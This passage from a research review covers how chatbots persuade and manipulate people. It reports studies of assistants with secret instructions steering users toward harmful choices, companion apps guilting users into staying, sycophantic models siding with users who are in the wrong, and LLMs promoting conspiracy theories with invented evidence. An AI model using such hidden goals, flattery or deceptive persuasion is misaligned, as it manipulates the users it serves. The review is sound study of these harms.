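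The petition experiments tested a similar technique with LLMs and a more demanding action. Building up from small commitments worked about as well as the other persuasion strategies, so there is little sign that it is especially powerful.

### Angry customers and cheerful chatbots

A chatbot's human-like manner can make angry customers less satisfied. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues first analysed conversations with a telecommunications company's chatbot from 2016 and 2017. Angry customers who addressed the chatbot by name tended to give it lower ratings. This doesn't show that the chatbot's human-like manner caused their dissatisfaction, so the researchers then ran experiments.

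In one experiment, participants imagined that a new camera had arrived broken. To make some of them angry, their version of the story added a delayed delivery and unhelpful phone calls. Everyone then used a simulated service chat with either "Jamie", who had a face and said "I", or an "Automated Customer Service Center". Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the automated centre 2.58. Among the others, Jamie scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

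In another experiment, angry participants were less willing to buy from the company after talking to Jamie, the human-like chatbot, than after talking to the other chatbot (2.73 against 3.57 on a seven-point scale). Crolic and colleagues argue that people expect more from a human-like chatbot, and that angry people punish the company when it disappoints them. Participants expected more from Jamie beforehand, but afterwards they judged the two chatbots about equally effective. The evidence that disappointment affects angry people differently is weaker, because a direct test of that difference was inconclusive.

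The penalty disappeared when the chatbot clearly solved the customer's problem, and also when it warned people not to expect too much. An LLM might therefore avoid the penalty by solving more problems, or make it worse by sounding more capable than it is. These experiments measured ratings and stated intentions, so they don't show whether angry customers would switch to another company.

Companies often tell their staff to be upbeat, but *Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) found across three studies that an AI agent may not get the same benefit from expressing positive emotion. The effect depended on the kind of relationship customers expected with the agent. Zhang advises companies to be cautious about having AI agents express emotion (*Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service*, Georgia Tech, 2022).

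Han and colleagues measured how customers rated the service. The closest evidence on LLMs comes from a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmer models were more engaging but users didn't find them more helpful. The trial didn't involve customer service, so it can't show whether a cheerful LLM makes customers more likely to stay or leave.

### Collecting debts

Borrowers who are behind on a loan usually know about the debt, so information alone may not be enough to make them pay. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers at a Chinese consumer lender. Both told borrowers what would happen if they defaulted and tried to get them to promise to pay. The AI could understand speech and answer questions, but its main upgrade during the study came in 2021, before LLM chatbots became common.

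The lender randomly assigned some overdue debts either to human callers throughout or to AI callers at first and humans from day six. By day five, borrowers called by AI had repaid a share of their overdue debt that was 12 percentage points smaller than the share repaid by those called by humans. After human callers took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely narrowed further over the next 11 months. These figures count later payments at slightly less than their full value, because money is worth more to a lender the sooner it arrives.

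Borrowers who first heard from an AI were also 1–2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. But when the first call came from a less effective human, such as an inexperienced one, repayments caught up within days. Choi and colleagues therefore suspect that contact from an AI leaves borrowers less willing to cooperate in the long term.

A second comparison shows what happens when humans never take over. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers permanently, but passed larger ones to humans within six days. Borrowers just above and just below the 300-yuan limit should be similar, so comparing them comes close to a randomised experiment. The AI's shortfall peaked at 9 percentage points after about a month and was still around 5 points after a year.

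Human callers phoned borrowers nearly one more time a day than the AI did, which may explain part of the early gap. But even on the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise made to the AI.

Borrowers kept their promises to the AI less often than their promises to human callers, though the opposite would be expected if only the most willing borrowers made promises to the AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine, which could only apply if borrowers realised they were talking to one. Poor conversation could also explain some of the gap, since the AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter on average and its main upgrade raised early repayments by 3 points.

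At another lender, AI agents sometimes collected far more from borrowers than human workers did. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised field experiments in which the AI did not disclose that it was an AI. It outperformed human workers by 49–94% when it expressed positive emotions to borrowers with minor delays and negative emotions to those who were repeatedly late. When the emotions didn't suit the case, it did worse than human workers because it kept following its instructions.

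The undisclosed AI's success suggests that machines aren't always worse at collecting debts. If borrowers took the AI for a person, they may have felt as obligated to it as they would to a person. The experiments also show that the emotions an agent expresses can affect what people do. But the company matched the emotion to the borrower's payment record, so the result doesn't show that detecting a borrower's feelings would help.

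The experiment with charity donations showed that LLMs can persuade people to give away money. But those donors were giving away part of a small bonus, which is easier than finding money for an overdue loan. To test whether a machine has less influence over borrowers than a human does, a lender could have the same LLM make every call and randomly vary whether it says that it is an AI.

### Advertising inside chatbots

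AI can influence purchases by writing ordinary advertisements. In another experiment by Fang and colleagues, the retailer sent marketing notifications to 13.7 million customers. It assigned half to a group in which about 40% received AI-written messages, and half to a group that received messages written by staff. The AI wrote almost 2.7 million different messages, and the staff wrote roughly 2,000.

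The AI messages brought in about five more buyers per 100,000 people assigned to receive them, a relative increase of 3%. The effect on total sales could be due to chance. AI-written titles for Google advertisements did no better than the originals and may have done worse. These effects are much smaller than the chatbot's, but the people who used the chatbot had already shown interest in a product, and the chatbot's comparison group got no help.

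A chatbot can place an advertised product prominently and also tailor a sales pitch to the conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments with 2,012 people designed to separate the effects of position and pitch. One group used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored products higher. Another used a chatbot that listed sponsored products first but described them neutrally, and a third used a chatbot that promoted them. The experiments measured whether people selected a sponsored product, so comparing the two chatbot groups isolates the effect of the sales pitch.

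Of two further versions of the chatbot, one warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored products, while the other had instructions to hide its intent. Comparing the labelled version with the ordinary promotional chatbot can show whether a warning helps people resist. This matters because a chatbot can work its promotion into what looks like impartial advice, unlike a search advertisement that a label sets apart from the other results.

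Companies can get LLMs to promote products fairly easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier test of 23 LLMs, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when instructions gently steered them towards it. In its own tests of 12 LLMs, the most effective short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations to about 2% of their former rate in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users get this protection only if they suspect a bias or happen to ask for a table.

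Neither of these tests involved real buyers, who might have noticed the price and chosen another flight. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which studies shopping advice in actual chats, also warns that a recommendation is not evidence of a completed purchase. Recommendations may become easier to link to purchases as assistants begin to handle bookings. A company could then randomly vary which products its assistant recommends and record what users buy, return and buy again.

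## When does the influence work against the user?

A chatbot with a hidden goal can steer people towards bad choices, and most of them still find it helpful. Chatbots can also work against users without anyone planning it, for example by siding with a user who is in the wrong in a quarrel. Most of the evidence comes from single conversations, so it shows changes in choices and intentions better than lasting harm.

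### Two questions to ask

To decide whether influence works against a user, it helps to ask whose goal it serves and whether the user would object if they learned how it worked.

Neither question is enough alone. A shop's chatbot that correctly tells a customer which charger fits helps both the shop and the customer. A smoker may resent a chatbot's reminders but still want to quit. The clearest cases fail both tests. If a companion app tells a user who is leaving that it will be lonely, and the company earns more the longer people stay, the plea serves the company and depends on the user not thinking about why it appeared.

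### Assistants with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on GPT-4o. Each person considered three invented situations about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options. One suited the needs described, and the other three were harmful in some way, like a cheap product whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. People rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again.

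The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. The second assistant had a secret instruction to steer the user towards one of the harmful options. The third had the same secret goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. For purchases, the paper's results section reports 61% with the second assistant and 28% with the neutral one, while its abstract reports 62% and 36%. The gap is large either way, at about 33 or 27 percentage points.

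The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched. A company that wanted to manipulate customers might therefore need only an LLM with a hidden goal, not expertise in psychology. The assistant with the list mostly used tactics that produce good feelings, and guilt trips made up only 2–5% of its replies. In the purchase situations, 87% of people with the second assistant found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

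Nobody in this experiment spent their own money or risked a real friendship, so people may have deferred to the assistant more than they would in real life. The experiment also compared an assistant that had a hidden goal with a neutral one, not with one that openly argued for the same option, so it can't show how much the secrecy mattered. Hidden goals don't always have much effect, either. Eight weeks of covert political argument by another chatbot barely changed users' opinions, although it had to wait for users to raise the subject.

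### Companions that resist a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, especially after a long conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps together answered 37.4% of goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, sent no manipulative messages.

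In an experiment to measure the effect on people, 1,161 adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Jessie's reply varied at random, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting such replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
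|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent. It looks large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The most effective hook kept people for about 82 extra seconds. That hook also left something unsaid, and if a friend said the same thing, many people would ask what it was. The experiment doesn't show whether such replies bring people back the next day.

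People stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

The hint kept people longest. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit the app. Competition between apps may therefore get rid of needy or threatening companions but leave the most effective tactic in place.

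The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies. An LLM that plays a clingy character may have learned clingy goodbyes from its training data. But Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without clinging to them, and at the time it had no advertising or paid extras.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can be sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user, without any hidden plan. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 LLMs 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the LLMs sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

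The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an LLM that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point, or 10%, lower. In the other two experiments, which used imagined quarrels, willingness was 28% and 21% lower.

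Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Writing a letter is closer to taking action than giving a rating is, but this analysis was exploratory, and the study doesn't show how many people made up afterwards.

The experiments had no neutral advice for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical model making people more apologetic. People online had already judged the participant to be in the wrong in the imagined quarrels, but some participants in the real quarrels may have had nothing to apologise for. If so, an LLM that talked them out of apologising did them no harm.

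A friendlier style made no detectable difference to people's judgements here, so the harm came from the content of the advice. But developers can't always change the style without changing the content, since training a model to be warmer can also make it agree with false beliefs more often.

Users like sycophancy, and it serves the company if it brings them back. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more willing to return. Developers who train models on users' immediate ratings may therefore produce sycophancy without wanting it. Users might still object if they knew how it worked. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and they would be less likely to do so if they knew the models were set to endorse them.

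### A year with AI companions

Single conversations can't show what happens to people who talk to a companion chatbot for months. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey, and those using them intensively then reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. The researchers suggest that time with the chatbot displaced time with people, which then lowered well-being.

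The links were tiny. A person whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued heavy use. Initial use had no reliable direct link to later well-being.

The researchers also didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so they can't tell which came first. Someone whose marriage ends may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company. This would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did no harm, or helped a little. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start, but not for everything that happened during the year. They measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell after people began to use chatbots more.

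Another problem is that 62.9% of the original group never took the second survey. Most of them had left the website through which the researchers recruited participants, possibly for reasons unrelated to chatbots. But the people who dropped out had been heavier users and had reported higher well-being than those who stayed. If many of them were still using companions happily, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but they couldn't know how the people who dropped out were doing by the time of the second survey.

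The randomised trials of companions and warmer models lasted only three or four weeks and found no average harm to social health. A year-long trial would provide more evidence, but few people would agree to use or give up a chatbot for that long.

### Arguing for what is false

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An LLM then argued for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

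| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

LLMs that argued for the truth were not consistently better at changing average beliefs than LLMs that argued for a conspiracy theory. People also rated GPT-4o as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy. This fits the finding that LLMs persuade by supplying many factual claims, since people can't check dozens of claims during a conversation.

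Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the rise in belief in the conspiracy by about two-thirds and barely reduced its ability to correct people. Belief rose less partly because in about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the conspiracy, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it was less convincing without invented evidence. It still raised belief somewhat, because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which checking each claim separately would miss.

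A developer can build much the same protection into a model. When tested without any instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three recent models usually complied.

The false beliefs were also easy to correct. When an LLM told participants it had misled them and rebutted its false claims, their belief fell below its starting level. But the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims that had misled them. A person misled by a real operator would probably not get such a quick or specific correction. The participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so the results don't show how easily an LLM could convert a firm sceptic.

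### Do warnings help?

A warning might put people on guard when they can't check every claim. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an LLM that argued for a political position, some participants read a few sentences explaining that LLMs can have motives beyond providing accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%).

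Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the LLM would argue for. This gave them no detectable extra protection, so a general warning may be enough. That would help companies and regulators, who often can't know what a particular operator has told a chatbot to do. The general warning did not measurably lower people's trust in AI as a whole.

The effect is larger than the 28% reduction from the warning about partisan bias, but the two studies used different topics and models, so the wording may not explain the difference. People in Orchinik and Rand's experiments also read the warning just before a single conversation. People may start to ignore a notice that appears every day.

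A warning can also make people resist good arguments. Both experiments concerned political questions with reasonable arguments on each side, so they can't show whether warned users would reject accurate advice about a vaccine. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning before honest and dishonest conversations and checking whether it reduces the chatbot's influence more in the dishonest ones.

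A warning that only tells people they are talking to an AI seems to do less. When Cheng and colleagues told some people that a sycophantic reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less but were just as influenced by it. The participants who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" also knew that Jessie was an AI. But disclosure did sharply reduce sales in the 2019 experiment with unsolicited phone calls.

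### Is every nudge manipulation?

Critics can object that no clear line separates manipulation from helpful nudges, which only change how options are arranged. If influence that people don't notice is manipulation, nearly every chatbot manipulates its users. An exercise chatbot that picks the moment when someone is most likely to say yes takes advantage of a habit the user may not know about. A vaccination chatbot asks people to choose a day because those who choose one are more likely to turn up. Even a chatbot that tried to stay neutral would have to list one option first.

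The test is whether the influence would still work if the chatbot explained it. If the vaccination chatbot explained why it asks people to pick a day, most people who wanted the vaccine would probably still choose one. If a companion chatbot explained that it hints at secrets to keep people on the app, the hints would lose much of their effect. Consent can also change the answer. Someone who sets a coaching chatbot to make them feel guilty about missed walks knows how the guilt works and has chosen the goal, whereas an employer who secretly chose the same setting would be manipulating them.

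Some cases are hard to judge because people differ in what they would object to and may not know until it happens. Researchers could test this by explaining to a random half of participants, after a conversation, how the chatbot had tried to influence them, and then letting everyone revise their choice. If many more people in that half changed their minds, the influence had depended on their not knowing about it. The corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments were similar to this explanation, but they also rebutted the false claims, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of learning about the deception.

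### What the law covers

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

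This threshold leaves ordinary nudges legal, which partly answers the worry about where to draw the line. It probably also leaves many companion apps' goodbye messages legal, since 82 extra seconds of chat is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a better case if it could show that such messages kept a dependent user on the app night after night.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as faces and voices, so the ban would affect a tutor like Affective AutoTutor, which monitored students through a camera, but probably not an LLM tutor that detects frustration in what a student types.

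California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) instead regulates a type of product, the companion chatbot. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines companion chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, so a sales assistant with a hidden goal would normally not be covered.

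California's *Business and Professions Code § 22602* (2025) requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. California also lets people injured by a violation sue. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year on how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. None of these duties stops a companion from pleading with an adult to stay, and the experiments give little reason to expect disclosure alone to protect someone who already knows the companion is an AI.

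A second California law goes further for children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the law. A time limit works without proof that a chatbot manipulated a child into staying, but it also cuts short conversations that help the child.

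## How well has the influence been measured?

Most studies of health chatbots are small and short, and many rely on what people say they did. The larger trials in education and customer service have better records, such as exam scores and sales. In all three fields, trials usually test a whole product, so they can't show which features caused any effect.

### What health studies measured

*The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of text-based chatbots published before March 2024. Thirty-three of them reported results for health behaviour.

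| Feature | Studies |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 14 of 33 |
| Follow-up after the programme ended | 5 of 33 |
| Test in a real-world setting | 4 of 33 |
| Design based on a named theory | 28 of 43 |
| Measure of how much people used or liked the chatbot | 37 of 43 |
| Evidence on cost | 0 of 43 |

The 33 studies included 120 comparisons, and 98 of them (82%) favoured the chatbot. That count includes differences small enough to be chance, and some comparisons were only between the same people's results before and after using a chatbot. Just 43 comparisons exceeded 0.5, the reviewers' threshold for a moderate effect. This count is also hard to interpret, because the reviewers applied the same threshold to odds ratios, for which 1 means no difference.

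The review also defines behaviour loosely. Stress management was the second most common target, after exercise, but stress is a feeling. One of the two smoking studies with a later follow-up measured people's confidence and readiness to quit, which are attitudes.

The few later follow-ups give mixed results. The other smoking study still found a large effect at 52 weeks, but two randomised trials found no consistent reduction in stress up to 12 weeks after the programme. In a study of eating disorder symptoms, the chatbot group's advantage fell from 0.41 SD at 12 weeks to 0.20 SD at 24 weeks.

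A study doesn't test a theory just by basing a chatbot on it. The most common theory was cognitive behavioural therapy, and to test it, a study has to measure changes in people's thinking as well as the outcome.

*Large language models for promoting physical activity* covers 13 studies of LLMs. Only three collected objective activity data, and only two followed people over time. The rest relied mainly on self-reports or experts' ratings. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, a review of chatbots for conditions such as heart disease and diabetes, found that most evaluations were small and short and focused on usability or perceived quality.

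Research on social robots has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies. Sensors recorded behaviour in 13 of them, researchers coded it from video in 12 and watched it directly in four, and eight used self-reports. Some studies used more than one method. Researchers can more easily observe someone exercising in front of a robot than someone who talks to a phone and goes for a walk later. But 25 of the studies consisted of a single session, so they recorded what people did in the robot's presence and little about their habits.

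Random assignment doesn't remove every problem. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* rated four randomised trials for risk of bias, and none was at low risk on all five criteria. The usual problems were missing results, short follow-up and technical faults.

These counts apply only to health. The four large tutor trials from 2026 all used tests, exams or course grades, so self-report is less of a problem in education. The more important gap there is whether students still know the material months later. In customer service, the experiments on sales and debts used company records, but several experiments on a chatbot's manner did not.

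### Unreported prompts and retired models

An LLM chatbot's behaviour depends on its prompt, which is the instructions and other text the model receives. Researchers therefore need the prompt to repeat a study, just as they would need the dose to repeat a drug trial.

*Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 137 studies of chatbot health advice, 44 of which did not share their full prompts. All but one of the studies failed to describe how the researchers had developed and tested the prompt. Without that description, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried twenty prompts and reported only the best one, which would make the chatbot look more reliable than it is.

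Incze and colleagues' review covers 12 studies that examined prompts. Only three reported the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's replies to the same input vary. Seven of the 12 used simulated cases instead of real users, and only one measured clinical outcomes.

Small changes to a prompt can have large and unexpected effects. In one study, LLMs wrote instructions for patients taking medicines. Adding requirements to the prompt, including one to avoid bias, raised the share of fully adequate instructions from 6.7% to 17.3%, but it also raised the share that could lead someone to take a medicine incorrectly from 24.0% to 31.7%. In another study, adding the patient information leaflet to the prompt cut such errors from 37.3% to 16.9%. If a report says only that "GPT-4 wrote the instructions", readers can't tell which of these results to expect.

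Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun an experiment that used it, even if the prompt was published. The same prompt can produce different replies from a newer model, and a company may update a model without changing its name. If a new trial gets a different result, the original finding may have been a fluke, or the new model may behave differently.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using a model that anyone can download and keep, as the month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots did. They can also publish the exact model version, the settings and, with participants' consent, the conversations. Transcripts show what the chatbot did, although they don't let anyone rerun the trial.

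### Asking people whether a message is persuasive

Many studies measure neither attitudes nor behaviour and instead ask people how persuasive they found a message. Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019), in *Can I Influence You?*, developed a nine-item questionnaire for this purpose. People rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 7, and the items form three groups:

- Effectiveness, such as "This message causes me to make some changes in my behavior"
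- Quality, such as "This message is trustworthy"
- Capability, such as "This message has the potential to inspire users"

The researchers reduced 60 items from earlier studies to 30. They then had 92 people rate messages about healthy eating, and used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together, to choose the final nine items, which fell into three groups. To check the result, they had 134 people rate messages about email security, and the same three groups fitted those answers well.

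This kind of validation shows that the questionnaire measures opinions of a message consistently, but not that people who agree with "This message causes me to make some changes" go on to make any. Thomas and colleagues did not measure what participants ate or how they handled email.

In *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023) showed 3,001 Australian drinkers a message such as "Keep count of your drinks" and asked whether, for instance, it "makes me stop and think about my drinking". Three weeks later, 1,749 of them reported how often they had followed the advice. People who had rated the message one standard deviation higher on the scale reported following it 0.18 standard deviations more often, after adjusting for how often they had done so before. Finding the message easy to understand did not predict how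 often people reported following it.

The link is modest, and both measures are self-reported. It also comes from comparing people, but a designer choosing between two messages needs to know how the messages compare. Suppose keen walkers rate every message about walking highly and also walk a lot, while other people do neither. Ratings will then predict who walks, even if no message gets anyone to walk further.

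Ratings of perceived effectiveness are a poor guide to which message works better. Jongenelis and colleagues cite an analysis in which ratings correctly identified the more effective message only 58% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a more favourable correlation of 0.41, but that was with attitudes, not behaviour.

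People's ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness can also change without a matching change in its influence on their opinions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people debate an LLM while wearing a headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In half the conversations, the LLM received these readings and adapted its arguments to them. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adapting version 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Once they knew, the gap fell to 0.33 points. Across the whole study, the adapting version moved opinions 0.57 points further towards its own position. There was no clear sign that this advantage shrank after people found out, but with only 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a real drop.

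### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups. Since d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

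| Effect (SD) | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A medium effect by convention | 63 |
| 0.28 | Change in physical activity in Singh and colleagues' review | 200 |
| 0.11 | Health behaviours in Feng and colleagues' review | 1,300 |
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of covert political argument | 13,600 |

The median study in *Large language models for promoting physical activity* had 66 participants. Split into two groups of 33, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 0.69 SD, more than twice what the pooled trials suggest is realistic. Most of the trials in Singh and colleagues' review did not have much more statistical power.

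Trials of opinion are often larger, but they are also meant to detect smaller effects. If its three groups were equal in size, the eight-week political experiment had about 1,050 people in each, enough to detect an effect of about 0.12 SD. It is therefore good evidence that covert argument did not have a large effect, but it can't distinguish a tiny effect from none.

Actions that few people take are especially hard to study. To detect a rise in vaccination from 9% to 14%, a trial needs about 635 people in each group, nearly three times as many as the HPV chatbot trial had by its final survey.

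Researchers need fewer participants if they measure the outcome before the trial and adjust for it. If people's step counts at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves the number needed, because the required sample shrinks by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation (0.7² = 0.49). Dropout increases the number they have to recruit. If 30% of participants are likely to drop out, a trial that needs 200 people per group at the end has to start with about 286 per group.

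### Whole products and single features

Even a large trial can leave it unclear why a chatbot worked. Therabot combined daily prompts with sympathetic replies, so its trial can show that the combination relieved symptoms, but not that either feature would have done so alone.

Reviews try to fill this gap by sorting trials by chatbot features. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, for example, records whether the user or the chatbot took the initiative in each trial. But the trials may also differ in other ways, so isolating a feature's effect requires an experiment that varies only that feature.

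*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of empathy using three exercise coaches, built on GPT-4o, that differed only in how empathetically they replied. Thirteen people tried them over six weeks. Participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathetic versions were associated with a larger average rise in step counts.

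Thirteen people are far too few to establish this result, and they reported their own steps. They also used different versions in turn, so a habit that began with one coach could have carried over to the next. If the result held up, it would be a good reason to stop judging coaches by users' ratings. All three versions sent reminders every 48 hours, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of a coach contacting users first.

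In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 360 people to one of eight chatbots that asked for a charitable donation from a virtual €10. Each chatbot was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The combined style changed how people felt and what they thought of the chatbot, but had no reliable effect on donations. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less but tended to donate more when one asked.

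Each chatbot had only about 45 users, but the design let researchers compare all 180 people who had an optimistic chatbot with all 180 who had a pessimistic one. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a smaller effect on giving.

### A two-by-two experiment

The same approach could separate the effects of proactivity from those of emotional intelligence. Researchers would build four versions of an exercise coach on the same LLM, with the same goals, advice and step counter. Two would start conversations and two would wait for the user to start them. Within each pair, one version would adapt its replies to the user's feelings and the other would give the same advice in a neutral tone.

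Each person would get one version at random. Everyone's phone would record their steps for 12 weeks, and again three months after the chatbot was switched off. The table gives invented results, in average steps a day.

| | Neutral replies | Responds to feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Speaks first | 6,300 | 6,800 |

Speaking first adds 300 steps with neutral replies and 700 with emotional replies, an average of 500. Responding to feelings adds 100 steps when the chatbot waits and 500 when it speaks first, an average of 300. Each feature adds 400 more steps when the other is present, an interaction that separate trials of each feature would not detect.

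A statistical interaction is plausible, because a chatbot that waits has fewer conversations in which to respond to anyone's feelings. For the same reason, researchers should count the steps of everyone they assigned to a version, including people who never wrote to it. Counting only active users would compare the most motivated people in one group with a broader mix in another.

Wei and colleagues' preliminary tests show how strongly the effect of one chatbot feature can depend on another. Judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the LLM had both the bodily readings and an instruction to use them, compared with 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8% with the readings alone. The main experiment also had a two-by-two design, but participants always learned about the readings halfway through, so tiredness or practice could explain any difference between the two halves.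 In the exercise trial, randomly assigning participants to all four versions would avoid this problem.

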